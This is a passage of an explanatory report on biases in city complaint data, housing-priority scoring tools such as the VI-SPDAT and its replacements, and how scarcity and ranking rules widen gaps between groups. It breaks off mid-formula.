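In a neighborhood with average characteristics, the model estimates that one household has about an 8% chance per winter of reporting a heating problem. A three-apartment building with a heating problem therefore has a 21% chance of entering the records, compared with 98% for a building with 50 apartments. To fit the model, the software estimates how likely each building without complaints is to have had a problem, adjusts both halves of the model to these estimates, and repeats the two steps until the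 results stabilize.

A second analysis covered only buildings with at least one complaint. It compared calls per apartment and per day the problem lasted among buildings of similar size with problems of similar duration.

Both analyses found less reporting in areas with more elderly residents, more households with children, and more people who speak an Asian language and limited English. But reporting was also lower in areas with higher rents and higher in areas with larger Black populations, the reverse of the pattern for street trees. Boxer and colleagues suspect that tenants who pay high rents often have a responsive landlord to call instead. If so, a missing complaint from an expensive building doesn't always mean that tenants are going without heat.

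Another possible explanation is that landlords neglect boilers more in some neighborhoods than the buildings' structure would suggest. The model assumes that neighborhood characteristics affect only reporting, not breakdowns, so the additional breakdowns can appear in its results as a greater willingness to call. The second analysis is less prone to this error, but it has to use the complaints themselves to estimate how long each problem lasted.

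On Staten Island, the approach identified an area with three apartment buildings for elderly people. The buildings have 265 apartments in total and a structure typical of buildings with heating problems, but the tenants made only 12 calls over eight winters. The study has no temperature readings or independent inspections to confirm that the heat failed there, though the city could find out by sending someone to knock on doors.

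### Comparing complaints with measured roads

Unlike the other studies, the Kansas City study had a direct measurement of need. The city's public works department had inspected the pavement on 29,884 street segments and scored each from 0 to 100. Kontokosta and Hong divided the city into squares 500 meters wide and calculated how many complaints about street conditions to expect from each, given its pavement condition, street length and number of properties. They then divided actual complaints by expected complaints to get each square's reporting rate. This is a looser sense of the term than the one used above, because it compares totals rather than measuring time.

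In the 407 squares with fewer complaints than expected, the median income was $35,626 and 55% of residents were Black. In the 583 squares with more complaints than expected, the figures were $76,768 and 11%. The pavement in the first group scored at least 20 points lower, and residents there were less satisfied with street maintenance. They called the city mostly about more serious problems, such as the condition of buildings. The city's median time to fix a pothole after a complaint was four days in both groups, so an audit of response times would have found nothing wrong.

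The researchers then calculated how three different rules would distribute about 1,665 pothole repairs across the city. The third rule multiplies each neighborhood's pothole complaints by the ratio of its expected street complaints to its actual street complaints.

| Rule for assigning repairs | Poorest quarter of neighborhoods | Richest quarter of neighborhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints alone | 413 | 401 |
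| Pavement scores alone | 543 | 319 |
| Complaints adjusted for reporting | 626 | 320 |

Under the first rule, the poorest neighborhoods get hardly more repairs than the richest, although their streets are worse. Both of the other rules change this, but it is harder to say which of them is better. The argument for combining complaints with pavement surveys is that surveys are expensive and soon out of date, while complaints arrive daily. But the adjusted rule assumes that complaints should rise in strict proportion to pavement damage. It gives the poorest quarter 83 more repairs than the rule based on pavement scores does, and without an independent count of potholes nobody can tell whether this is an improvement or an overcorrection.

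### Correcting reports with inspections

Many cities inspect some conditions themselves, though few inspect everything. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million New York complaints of 139 types with about a million inspections, which covered only five types: streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. They tried to keep only inspections that no complaint had triggered. For rodents, they picked out the weeks when inspectors had worked through an area block by block.

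Their model is a graph neural network, a type of machine learning model that can use connections between neighboring areas. It predicts the inspection rating for each area and type of problem, then uses that rating and the area's demographics to predict the chance of a complaint. Where inspections exist, the model can estimate how much complaints depend on conditions and how much on who lives there. For the 134 problem types without inspections, it uses the average reporting pattern of the five types that have them.

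On later data, the predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the true ones. The correlation was only 0.10 for a model trained on complaints alone, so complaints by themselves were almost useless for finding the worst places. Most of the improvement came from the inspections. Complaints were valuable for predicting rodent ratings when inspections were scarce, but they added very little for the other four types. The real data can't show whether the predictions are accurate for the 134 types that nobody inspected independently.

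This gives cities a strong reason to send some inspectors to places nobody has complained about, and a much weaker reason to buy a more sophisticated model of the complaints.

The three New York studies also differ on which areas report less when a problem exists. The heating column is based on the model of whether a household calls at all.

| Area with | Street trees | Heating | Five inspected types |
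|---|---|---|---|
| Higher incomes or rents | more reporting | less | more |
| More graduates | more | less | more |
| Older residents | less | less | more |
| More White residents | more | not tested | more |
| More Black residents | less | more | not tested |

Some of the differences may come from the methods, but some are probably real, because people notice a fallen tree and a cold radiator in different ways and have different people to call. A city could make matters worse if it applied a correction estimated from tree complaints to heating complaints. Boxer and colleagues warn against using their results for other problems or other cities.

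### Fairness per complaint

A city may try to make a system fair by adding a fairness goal to the quantity it optimizes. If the goal counts complaints, it inherits the reporting gap. Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, trained software to sort complaints to New York's buildings department, for example about boilers, scaffolds and elevators, into those to escalate and those that can wait. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out decisions and adjusts them to earn a higher numerical reward. Part of the reward was an equity term, which in its original form was:

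equity term = −| escalations ÷ complaints in richer areas − escalations ÷ complaints in poorer areas |

The equity term reaches its maximum, zero, when both areas have the same rate of correct escalations per complaint. Suppose richer and poorer areas have 1,000 hazards each, but residents report 600 in the richer areas and 300 in the poorer ones. If the city correctly escalates 60 complaints from the richer areas and 30 from the poorer ones, the rate is 10% in both and the equity term is zero. But the richer areas get twice as many escalations per hazard, 6% against 3%. Giving each group 45 of the 90 escalations would lower the reward.

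Aldridge and colleagues recognize this problem and propose dividing by the estimated number of incidents instead. But their formula for that estimate reverses the effect of duplicates. It sets the chance of a report at one minus the share of complaints that are duplicates, so more duplicates imply less reporting. In the method of Liu and colleagues, they imply more. In the example above, Northside had 120 complaints, including 80 duplicates, and Southside had 60, including 20 duplicates. The formula would estimate 360 incidents in Northside and 90 in Southside, when the better estimates are about 40 and 51. A city that used it would send even more help to the neighborhood that already calls the most.

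The paper also leaves it to future work to apply the duplicate method to the department's data. It reports that the software came close to treating income groups equally while handling 4% to 7% fewer complaints. This result is best read as equal treatment per complaint, which may be far from equal treatment per hazard.

### AI agents that take complaints

Cities are changing how people report problems, which could narrow or widen the gaps. Kansas City planned to use AI to categorize residents' requests and route them to the right department, according to Axios' *Kansas City will start using AI to improve 311 services* (2025). A Utah dispatch center scheduled an AI assistant to start taking routine non-emergency calls on December 4, 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

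In Riverside, California, 311 callers can choose between a city employee and an AI agent that accepts service requests. TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026) reports that the agent had handled 8,919 calls, while employees had answered about 129,000. About a quarter of the agent's callers ended up with a human operator. The city kept the choice because people had complained to other agencies that offered no alternative to AI. These totals don't show whether the agent brought in people who would otherwise not have called, or which callers gave up on it.

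An AI agent that answers at night and in many languages might well increase reporting among people who rarely call, but a poor one could put them off. Donnelly (2026), in *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, describes typing "sewer backup" into the AI search of New York's 311 app after midnight, with the building full of fumes, and not getting the right answer. This is the experience of one person, a persistent journalist. Someone with less time or weaker English might have stopped there, and the city would have no record of the attempt.

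A city could measure an agent's effect on reports of public problems, such as fallen branches, by comparing each neighborhood's estimated reporting rate before and after introducing the agent. This works only if the agent logs every duplicate report. If it tells a second caller that the city already knows about a branch but doesn't log the call, the estimated rate will fall even if people call as often as before.

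## Scoring homeless people for housing

Coordinated entry, the US system for ranking homeless people for housing, has mostly scored people on their answers in an interview, and those with the highest scores have usually received the first offers. Getting an apartment has therefore often depended on what a person was willing to say in that interview.

### From an interview to a place in the queue

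The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) divides the process into access, assessment and matching. People enter through a shelter, an outreach worker or a hotline. A case manager then asks a standard set of questions and enters the answers in a database that the area's agencies share. When an apartment becomes vacant, staff called matchers search the database for the highest-ranked person who meets the building's conditions, such as being a veteran.

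The main offers are permanent supportive housing, which provides a subsidized apartment and services such as mental health care with no time limit, and rapid re-housing, which helps with rent for a limited period.

Each area can choose its own questionnaire. Austin wrote its own, according to the Austin/Travis County Homelessness Response System's *Coordinated Assessment Policy* (2021). Many other areas adopted the VI-SPDAT, which was free and already built into many local databases. The consultancy OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions launched it in 2013, originally for a campaign to house 100,000 people. They combined OrgCode's screening questions with an index that drew on research into early deaths among homeless people in Boston.

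Most of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and certain answers add a point. For example, a person who has taken an ambulance at least four times in the past six months gets one point. Other points come from owing someone money, sharing needles or having been attacked. CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*, the 2023 report of a three-year research project in Los Angeles, gives the recommended use of the total:

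| Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | No housing program, though other support is possible |
| 4 to 7 | Assess for rapid re-housing |
| 8 or more | Assess for permanent supportive housing |

More than 60% of the people assessed in Los Angeles scored high enough for permanent supportive housing, far more than the area could house, so matchers started with the highest scores. *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People*, a 2023 investigation by The Markup, cites a matcher who said they looked first at people with scores of 17, 16 and 15. At that end of the scale, someone could miss out on an offer because one or two of their problems went unreported.

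### What people tell a stranger

The questionnaire gives points for facts that people have good reason to hide. Admitting to drug use or a recent arrest raises a person's score, but elsewhere the same admission can lose them a job or a shelter bed. The people answering often couldn't tell that this interview was different. The Markup found that Los Angeles told case managers not to volunteer the score or explain how it worked, so that clients would not feel like numbers.

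Suppose two groups have the same needs, and each would average 10 points if its members answered every question fully. Six of those points come from questions about trauma, drugs, mental illness and jail. If one group discloses enough to average five of the six points and the other enough to average three, their average scores will be 9 and 7, and the difference will come entirely from how much they disclosed.

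Chantel Jones, a Black woman who lived in a shelter on Skid Row, scored too low for housing when she first took the survey. She asked her case manager why, and he didn't know. A couple of years later she took it again with a case manager she trusted more, and talked more openly about her drinking and mental health. Her score rose, and about a year later she moved into a studio apartment.

Jones's circumstances may also have changed between the interviews, but other people describe the same problem. The CESTTRR researchers interviewed 20 staff members and 10 clients, who said that the assessment often took place at the first meeting. One client hadn't realized it was an assessment. In a separate survey of 45 service providers, more than two-thirds said that the sensitivity of the questions was a serious challenge. Only 13% (about six people) thought the tool worked very well for White clients,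 and 6% (about three people) thought so for Black clients. With so few respondents, these figures are better evidence that staff distrusted the tool in general than that it worked worse for Black clients.

Interviewers can also push scores up. A matcher told The Markup about case managers whose clients all seemed to score 17, because the case managers knew that a high score led to housing. A client's rank then depends partly on which case manager they get.

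### Gaps between groups

Several studies have found that White people receive higher scores. In 2019, Catriona Wilkey and colleagues analyzed data from four areas in Oregon, Virginia and Washington. According to CESTTRR's summary, people of color were 32% less likely than White people to receive a high score. Most parts of the questionnaire favored problems that White people were more likely to report, such as sleeping on the street and substance use. Courtney Cronley found that White women scored higher than Black women, although both groups had similarly raised odds of reporting trauma or abuse.

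The Markup analyzed more than 130,000 Los Angeles surveys going back to 2016 and found a gap every year. The table gives the share of each group that reached the highest priority level in 2021.

| | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 25 and over | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| People under 25, on a youth version | 67% | 56% | 46% |

Dennis Culhane, a homelessness researcher, suggested to The Markup that Black people may be more hesitant to describe their history with doctors or the police. Wilkey's results suggest that the choice of questions also matters. A city would need to know which explanation is right, because building trust before the interview would help with hesitancy but not with poorly chosen questions.

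One group may score lower on average because it really is in less danger, so a gap in scores isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Chronically Inaccurate*, Rehn (2026) looked for stronger evidence of error in 57,767 Utah records from the VI-SPDAT and three related tools. Rehn used differential item functioning, which checks whether people with the same overall vulnerability get different results on a particular question. People of color received lower scores than White people, men lower than women, older adults lower than younger adults, and veterans lower than non-veterans. This method usually estimates overall vulnerability from the questionnaire itself, so it can miss a group that withholds information on every question.

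Rehn therefore also compared how soon people returned to a shelter. The median was 28 days for people who received no housing assistance, 841 days for those who received rapid re-housing, and 1,522 days for those in permanent supportive housing. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so those who received housing may have differed in other ways. But people of color had some of the highest rates of return when they weren't housed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they scored lower because they needed less help.

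The scores were also unstable. Utah clients got more consistent results when the same person reassessed them than when someone else did. *The Reliability and Validity of the VI-Spdat* (Fackler and Cronley, 2025) reviewed nine studies and concluded that the tool lacked stability, reliability and validity. Its scores correlated only weakly with physical health, mental health and past trauma.

OrgCode announced in December 2020 that communities should phase the tool out, and it then stopped investing in updates. It agreed that it had not designed the tool with racial equity in mind, but said that many critics blamed the tool for the way cities used it. OrgCode had meant the questionnaire as a quick triage before a fuller assessment, not as the decision itself. It also said that lawyers had advised against every attempt to include race or gender as a factor, on the grounds that this would violate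 fair housing law.

OrgCode has a point about how cities used the tool, since a fuller assessment could have caught some of the errors. But triage also has to identify the people in the most danger, and the Los Angeles study found that the VI-SPDAT could barely do this.

### Testing the score in Los Angeles

The CESTTRR researchers linked 71,747 assessments of 54,543 people, carried out between July 2015 and October 2018, to the records of county agencies. They then checked whether each person had an adverse event in the two years after the assessment. Any of the following counted:

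- an emergency or inpatient visit at a county health facility
- a crisis stabilization episode at a county mental health facility
- a jail booking or probation
- a substance use diagnosis at a county facility
- a death recorded by the medical examiner

The researchers chose this target with an advisory board of service providers and people who had been homeless, and with a group of local officials and funders. They had considered using deaths alone, but the available records covered only some deaths, and the people in those records were much more likely to be White than the system's clients were.

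If permanent housing had kept people out of the hospital, a model trained on their records would underestimate the risk for similar people and give them low scores. Black clients had received housing at higher rates, so this error could have hurt them most. To avoid it, the researchers estimated what would have happened to housed people without housing, based on similar people who had not received it. The results barely changed when they assumed instead that housing had no effect, or that it had a much larger one.

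The VI-SPDAT had an AUC of 0.54, only slightly better than guessing.

To compare errors between groups, the researchers used the generalized false negative rate:

generalized false negative rate = E[1 − p | Y = 1]

Here p is the predicted probability of an adverse event, Y = 1 means that the event happened, and E is the average. Suppose the tool gave probabilities of 70%, 40% and 10% to three people who all had an adverse event. The predictions fell short of 100% by 30, 60 and 90 percentage points, so the rate is the average of these, 60%. An ordinary false negative rate requires a cutoff, but this version uses the whole range of scores.

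For the VI-SPDAT, the rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for Black clients and 3.2 points higher for Latinx clients than for White clients. So among people who later had an adverse event, the tool had given Black clients lower probabilities on average than White clients. This is better evidence of bias than a simple gap in scores, because it compares people with the same recorded outcome.

Black people made up 51% of the people placed in permanent supportive housing from 2016 to 2018, a larger share than if the area had selected people by any of the VI-SPDAT cutoffs the researchers examined. Other parts of the process, which the study could not observe, must have offset the effect of the scores, so the scores alone don't show that Black people received less housing.

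### How the revised tool closed the gaps

The researchers used the same answers to build a better scoring system. A model optimized only for accuracy reached an AUC of 0.64. It reduced the gap for Black clients but created a new one for people aged 60 and over.

They then changed some of the outcomes in the training data. Among people in the favored group who had had an adverse event, they relabeled those with the lowest predicted risk as not having had one. Among people in the disadvantaged group who had not had an event, they relabeled those with the highest predicted risk as having had one. They increased the number of changes until the gaps were below one percentage point, while keeping the AUC above 0.60. They ran the final test on unaltered data from 24,398 assessments set aside at the start.

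| | VI-SPDAT | Optimized for accuracy | Revised tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Generalized false negative rate, White clients | 54% | 55% | 61% |
| Generalized false negative rate, Black clients | 60% | 58% | 61% |
| Gap between Black and White clients, in points | 5.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Gap between Latinx and White clients, in points | 3.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gap between people 60 and over and younger people, in points | −2.2 | 3.8 | 0.1 |

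CESTTRR describes the increase in AUC from 0.54 to 0.60 as an 11% improvement in accuracy. Guessing scores 0.5, so the tool's advantage over guessing more than doubled but is still small. Among the tenth of clients with the highest scores, 57% had an adverse event, compared with 49% under the VI-SPDAT.

The racial gap closed because the rate for White clients rose, not because the rate for Black clients fell. This can still help Black clients, who move up the queue when White clients move down. The rates are harder to interpret than the gaps, since they depend on how the researchers converted points into probabilities. But a small gap doesn't show that a tool is good at finding people in danger, because a tool that gave everyone the same probability would have no gap.

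The model needed only nine of the original questions. Community members found this too short and wanted some important topics back, so the final version has 19. The researchers also reduced the points for having been detained by law enforcement for more than 24 hours in the past six months. The model had assigned this 14 points, while other questions were worth one to three. The researchers lowered it to five, which kept the tool within their limits for accuracy and fairness.

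All of these results come from applying new weights to old answers. The revised tool also has new wording, and case managers are instructed to build trust first, find a private place and offer breaks. These changes address the main weakness of self-report, but nobody has shown that they make the scores more accurate. In the pilot, 18 case managers tried the tool with 49 clients, and 98% of the clients were comfortable with the process. The researchers did not keep the clients' answers, so the pilot could not test predictions. If people now disclose more, scores will rise, and the existing weights and cutoffs may no longer fit.

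### People who stay away from hospitals and jails

A more basic weakness of the study's target is that it counts events only when they reach certain public agencies. If a man with untreated diabetes collapses and an ambulance takes him to a private hospital, his emergency visit is not in the county health records. If a woman is attacked in her tent and sees no doctor, the attack is not counted. Both people can appear in the data as having gone two years without harm.

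A model that learns from county service records will give more points for characteristics that are common among people who use those services. The revised tool still asks about emergency rooms, ambulances, hospital stays, crisis services and detention, but it drops the VI-SPDAT's question about whether people avoid getting help when they are sick. CESTTRR doesn't explain why this question was dropped, but the omission is unsurprising given its method. The model could only give a question positive points or drop it, and people who avoid doctors probably have fewer recorded visits.

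The weight on detention has a similar explanation. The target includes jail bookings, so part of what a recent detention predicts is further detention. Someone who lives where police make many arrests may therefore score higher, and be more likely to get housing, than an equally vulnerable person elsewhere.

The fairness test can't detect these errors, because it uses the same records. The generalized false negative rate covers only people with a recorded event. In this invented example, 40 people in each group suffer serious harm, but half of those in group B never contact a county agency.

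| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who suffer serious harm | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, people with a recorded event | 40 | 20 |
| Average predicted probability for people with a recorded event | 50% | 50% |
| Average predicted probability for people without one | – | 20% |
| Generalized false negative rate in the audit | 50% | 50% |
| True generalized false negative rate | 50% | 65% |

The audit finds no gap, although the true gap is 15 points. No amount of additional county data would reveal it. Los Angeles would need evidence from outside these agencies, such as repeat interviews with a random sample of clients two years later.

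The study doesn't estimate how many people the target misses or which groups they belong to. Its finding that the VI-SPDAT gave lower scores to Black clients with recorded events still stands. It is unknown whether the revised tool is fair to people who have no recorded events because they avoid the agencies that would record them.

### Replacing the interview with records

The Los Angeles researchers also built a model that used about 100 pieces of information, including each client's past use of county services, and reached an AUC of 0.83. This is a strong reason to use administrative records instead of asking people about their trauma. But some of the improvement probably comes from predicting who will keep using the same agencies, which is not quite the same as predicting who is in danger.

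Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the VI-SPDAT with such a system in 2020. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, describe how the Allegheny Housing Assessment works. It uses records from jails, courts, child welfare, health care and homeless services, but not race. Three models predict whether, in the next 12 months, a person will:

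- spend time in jail
- have an inpatient stay for a behavioral health problem, paid for by Medicaid
- visit an emergency room at least four times, paid for by Medicaid

Each model produces a score from 1 to 20, and the county combines these scores into one from 1 to 10. Clients no longer need to sit through a 45-minute interview that focus groups said could retraumatize them.

Staff must interview people with thin records, using a short questionnaire called the Alt-AHA. This applies to anyone who has had a county identification number for less than 90 days, has recently moved to the county, has not lived there consistently or is fleeing domestic violence. The county then uses whichever score is higher, so a lack of records can't by itself push someone down the queue.

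Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single Black and White adults from January 2018 to March 2022. They counted a person as served if a housing program enrolled them, though enrollment did not always lead to an apartment.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score, before the change | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average score from records, after the change | 7.1 | 6.6 |
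| Served before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served after the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Assessed with the Alt-AHA after the change | 11.8% | 24.5% |

White clients no longer scored higher on average under the new tool, but they were still more likely to be served. Service rates were similar for Black and White clients whom the county ranked by their records, but among those who took the Alt-AHA, programs enrolled 30.0% of White clients and 15.4% of Black clients. This group had only 399 assessments, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for eligibility and other characteristics. White clients were also more likely to be chronically homeless, which can give people priority. The pandemic began shortly before the county switched tools, so it's hard to attribute any shift in service rates to the new tool alone.

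In Allegheny, White clients more often had thin records. They were less likely to have lived in the county consistently and had used fewer of its services. So a city can't assume that the group with the least data also faces the most discrimination. Black clients had more complete files, but a file full of jail and child welfare cases isn't an advantage in most other settings.

Taking the higher of two scores protects people with thin records, but it also gives them two chances at a high score. Suppose the two scores are unrelated and each has a 20% chance of being a 9 or a 10. Someone with both scores has a 36% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) of reaching that range, compared with 20% for someone with only one. In Allegheny, the two scores were uncorrelated among people who had both, but the advantage was probably smaller than in this example because Alt-AHA scores were lower on average. A county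 could reduce this advantage by combining the two scores into one estimate of risk instead of picking the higher one.

The questionnaire can't fix the gaps in the outcome data, either. It fills in what the county doesn't know about a person's past, but the county validated the Alt-AHA on the same three outcomes, two of which it records only for Medicaid patients. If an uninsured man goes to the emergency room five times, the county's data can still show no adverse health event.

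Interviews tend to miss people who don't trust the interviewer, while records miss new arrivals and people who avoid public agencies. Using both makes sense, provided the city checks them against an outcome measured independently of both.

### What cities use in late 2026

Replacing the VI-SPDAT does not necessarily remove the gaps. In *Examining Housing Prioritization Scores through an Intersectional and Critical Race Theory Framework*, Fackler, Joseph-McCatty and colleagues (2026) studied the Housing Prioritization Tool, which many areas now use instead. In one Midwestern city, White clients scored 25.9 on average and Black clients 21.0, but the difference fell to 1.3 points when the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Women scored lower than men, the opposite of the pattern in Utah, so a city can't assume that another tool's gaps apply to its own. Without data on later outcomes,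 the study can't show how much of either gap was an error.

Los Angeles reduced the role of the score before it had a replacement. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) required adults to have a score of at least 8 or a recommendation from a case conference. Staff then ranked them mainly by how long they had been homeless or enrolled in a program. The guidance also required identification and proof of a Social Security number, which had previously been only a preference. Staff could waive this requirement if nobody else in the county with the right documents was available. The new rules rely less on what people disclose, but they create a new disadvantage for rough sleepers, most of whom lacked a cellphone or the necessary documents in RAND's surveys.

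The 19-question tool is now in use as the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, or LA HAT. *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), a flyer from the county's homelessness department, HSH, advertises training sessions in April 2026 and describes the tool as the replacement for the VI-SPDAT for adults. A few months earlier, in the Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025), members were still asking how the new system would differ from the old one and whether a recent reduction in the minimum score had filled vacant apartments faster.

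The Seattle area has been moving the other way, from a simple rule back to an assessment. The regional homelessness authority, KCRHA, ranked people by how long they had been homeless, according to its *Assessment Pilot Workgroup Updates* (2025). That rule doesn't require anyone to discuss their trauma, but it ignores differences in danger between people who have been homeless equally long. After reviewing four alternatives to the VI-SPDAT, a working group proposed a short triage questionnaire followed by a vulnerability assessment. If committees approved, the authority planned to work with University of Washington researchers to test this proposal against its existing process.

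San Francisco wants to ask fewer questions and make more use of administrative data, as Allegheny does. According to the City of San Francisco's *Coordinated Entry (CE) Recommendations Timeline*, the city's homelessness board approved a preliminary scoring plan that includes equity testing and a better measure of medical vulnerability. In mid-2026, the board was still waiting for the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which also developed Allegheny's tool, to recommend questions. The finished work, or a new plan for completing it, is due by the board's November meeting.

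A federal dispute threatens the supply of housing that all these systems rank people for. The National Association of Counties' *HUD expected to revise CoC NOFO following court decision* (2026) reports that in August a court threw out HUD's plan to move much of its homelessness funding away from permanent supportive housing. On November 20, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down key changes in HUD's funding rules, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Win in Lawsuit Blocking Trump Administration's Latest Attempt* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. Los Angeles faces a separate threat. LAHSA's *Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System* (2026) reports that HUD announced in June that it would suspend all of the area's funding, which supports housing, shelter or services for 11,423 people.

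## How scarcity and cutoffs widen the gaps

A score only ranks people. The city still needs a rule that uses the ranking to decide who gets a place, and that rule can create gaps between groups even if every score is accurate. The size of the gaps depends on the number of places, so a budget cut can widen them even if the scoring stays the same.

### Strict ranking and weighted shares

Moon and Guha compare two common rules. Both begin by sorting people into tiers, such as high and low need. Under strict ranking, the city serves everyone in the highest tier before it serves anyone in the next. If the places run out partway through a tier, Moon and Guha assume that everyone in that tier has an equal chance:

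chance in tiers above the cutoff tier = 1

chance in the cutoff tier = places left ÷ people in the tier

chance in tiers below the cutoff tier = 0

Under weighted shares, each tier gets a fixed part of the places, so nobody's chance is zero:

chance = (tier's weight ÷ sum of all weights) × places ÷ people in the tier, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and the high-need tier includes 30 people from the first group and 10 from the second. With 100 places, strict ranking serves all 40 high-need people and leaves 60 places for the other 160, who each have a 37.5% chance of getting one. The first group gets about 56 places (30 + 0.375 × 70) and the second about 44 (10 + 0.375 × 90). With only 20 places, the 40 high-need people each have a 50% chance and nobody else gets a place, so the first group gets about 15 places and the second about 5.

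| Places | First group served | Second group served | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 44% | 12.5 points | 1.3 |
| 40 | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 3 |
| 20 | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 3 |
| 4 | 3% | 1% | 2 points | 3 |

People in the same tier have the same chance, whichever group they belong to. The gap arises because a larger share of the first group is in the high-need tier, and that difference matters more when few people outside the tier get anything.

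Now suppose the city uses weighted shares and gives 70% of the places to the high-need tier. With 20 places, it serves 13% of the first group and 7% of the second, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 3. But it serves only 14 people from the high-need tier instead of 20.

Weighted shares can even widen the gap when places are plentiful. With 100 places, weighted shares would give the high-need tier 70 places for 40 people. Moon and Guha's simplified model leaves that tier's 30 spare places unused, which gives a ratio of 1.6, worse than under strict ranking. A real city would probably give the spare places to the low-need tier, which would produce the same result as strict ranking.

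### Absolute and relative gaps

An audit that reports only the absolute gap can make a budget cut look like progress. When the number of places falls from 40 to 4, the gap between the two groups' chances of getting one shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, because so few places remain. A member of the second group is still only a third as likely to get a place as a member of the first.

Ratios can mislead too. If a program has only 4 places, a ratio of 3 means that one group gets three places and the other gets one, and the city could close the gap by moving a single place. In a generous program, the ratio can hide a large difference in who is left out. If 99% of one group and 97% of another get a place, the ratio is only 1.02, but people in the second group are three times as likely to miss out. An audit should give both measures and the number of places. If the program serves nearly everyone,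 the audit should also compare the shares left out.

Moon and Guha illustrate this with shelter data from a large North American city, comparing refugee claimants with other residents. Refugee claimants are more likely to be in families, so a rule that puts families before single adults favors them. If 5% of the shelter population can get housing, strict ranking houses about 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of others. This gives refugee claimants a 26% better chance, though a policymaker might dismiss the difference because it is only about one percentage point. Weights of 70% for families and 30% for single adults, which Moon and Guha chose arbitrarily, reduce the advantage to 13%.

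Moon and Guha also conclude that relative gaps under strict ranking can grow without limit as resources shrink, but this happens only under certain conditions. In the table above, the ratio stops growing at 3 once all the places go to the high-need tier, and it also levels off in the shelter example. It keeps growing if the ranking is fine-grained enough and one group becomes steadily rarer toward the top.

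Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the cutoff is one standard deviation above the first group's average, members of the first group are 2.4 times as likely to get a place as members of the second. With a cutoff at two standard deviations, they are 3.7 times as likely, and at three, 5.8 times. A small bias in a score therefore widens the gap more when places are scarce, as in Los Angeles, where matchers looked first at people with VI-SPDAT scores of 15 to 17.

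### Better predictions or more places

A city with some extra money can spend it on a better score or on more capacity. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare these options using the prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from adding capacity ÷ gain from improving predictions

Both gains are increases in the share of the worst-off people the system finds. The city should add capacity if the cost of the added capacity divided by the cost of the better predictions is less than this ratio.

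In one model, better predictions are most valuable at two extremes. If a city knows almost nothing about who is at risk, even a crude score helps a lot. If its predictions are nearly perfect and it has exactly enough capacity for everyone in need, removing the last errors is also valuable. Most real systems are somewhere in between, where extra capacity usually helps more than better prediction, particularly if the city can screen only a small part of the population.

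The researchers tested this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, then used it to predict how long those who became unemployed in 2015 would stay out of work. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long they did. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% found 56%. The agency would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers to find three-quarters of the long-term unemployed.

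A much simpler model, a decision tree whose short series of questions fits on a single sheet of paper, found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at high risk. Caseworkers can explain such a tree to clients, and an agency that uses one could spend the savings on screening more people.

The researchers compared the two options by simulating better predictions, shrinking everyone's errors in the same proportion. Collecting data on people with few records could be worth more than this simulation suggests, because their scores are the most likely to stay below a high cutoff.

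The choice between spending on data and spending on transfers also depends on how a planner values helping the very poorest. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cash transfer program using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. Surveying a household costs about $13, and each transfer is $100. The program starts with data on 20% of households and enough money to help 5%. If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, this is already the right balance between data and transfers.

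If a transfer counts for more when the recipient is poorer, the program should survey more households, even though it could then afford fewer transfers. The researchers used a standard formula from development economics, under which $100 is worth about seven times as much to a household living on $500 a year as to one living on $1,000. So a city that wants to put the worst-off first has more reason to pay for better data than one that counts everyone below a poverty line equally.

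In a second German case from the same study, most of the gain from prediction came from jobseekers' past contact with the employment agency, and collecting other information added comparatively little. Relying on that history is convenient for the agency, but recent immigrants and people who have never claimed benefits don't have one.

Gathering more data also takes time, and Shirali and colleagues' study of waiting found that a ranking can get worse in the meantime because the people at the highest risk drop out first. In their model, a larger budget also favors acting earlier, because a planner with many places can tolerate including some people by mistake, while one with few places gains more from a precise ranking. They found the same pattern in simulations based on US school dropout data.

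### Scoring people or choosing neighborhoods

A city may not need individual scores at all. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, compare them with sending help to the neediest neighborhoods, schools or hospitals. In the simplest version of their model, the city serves everyone in the neighborhoods it chooses, and neighborhoods are spread evenly between the best-off and the worst-off. Then:

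share of places that reach people in need ≥ 1 − h + g × h × (1 − b)

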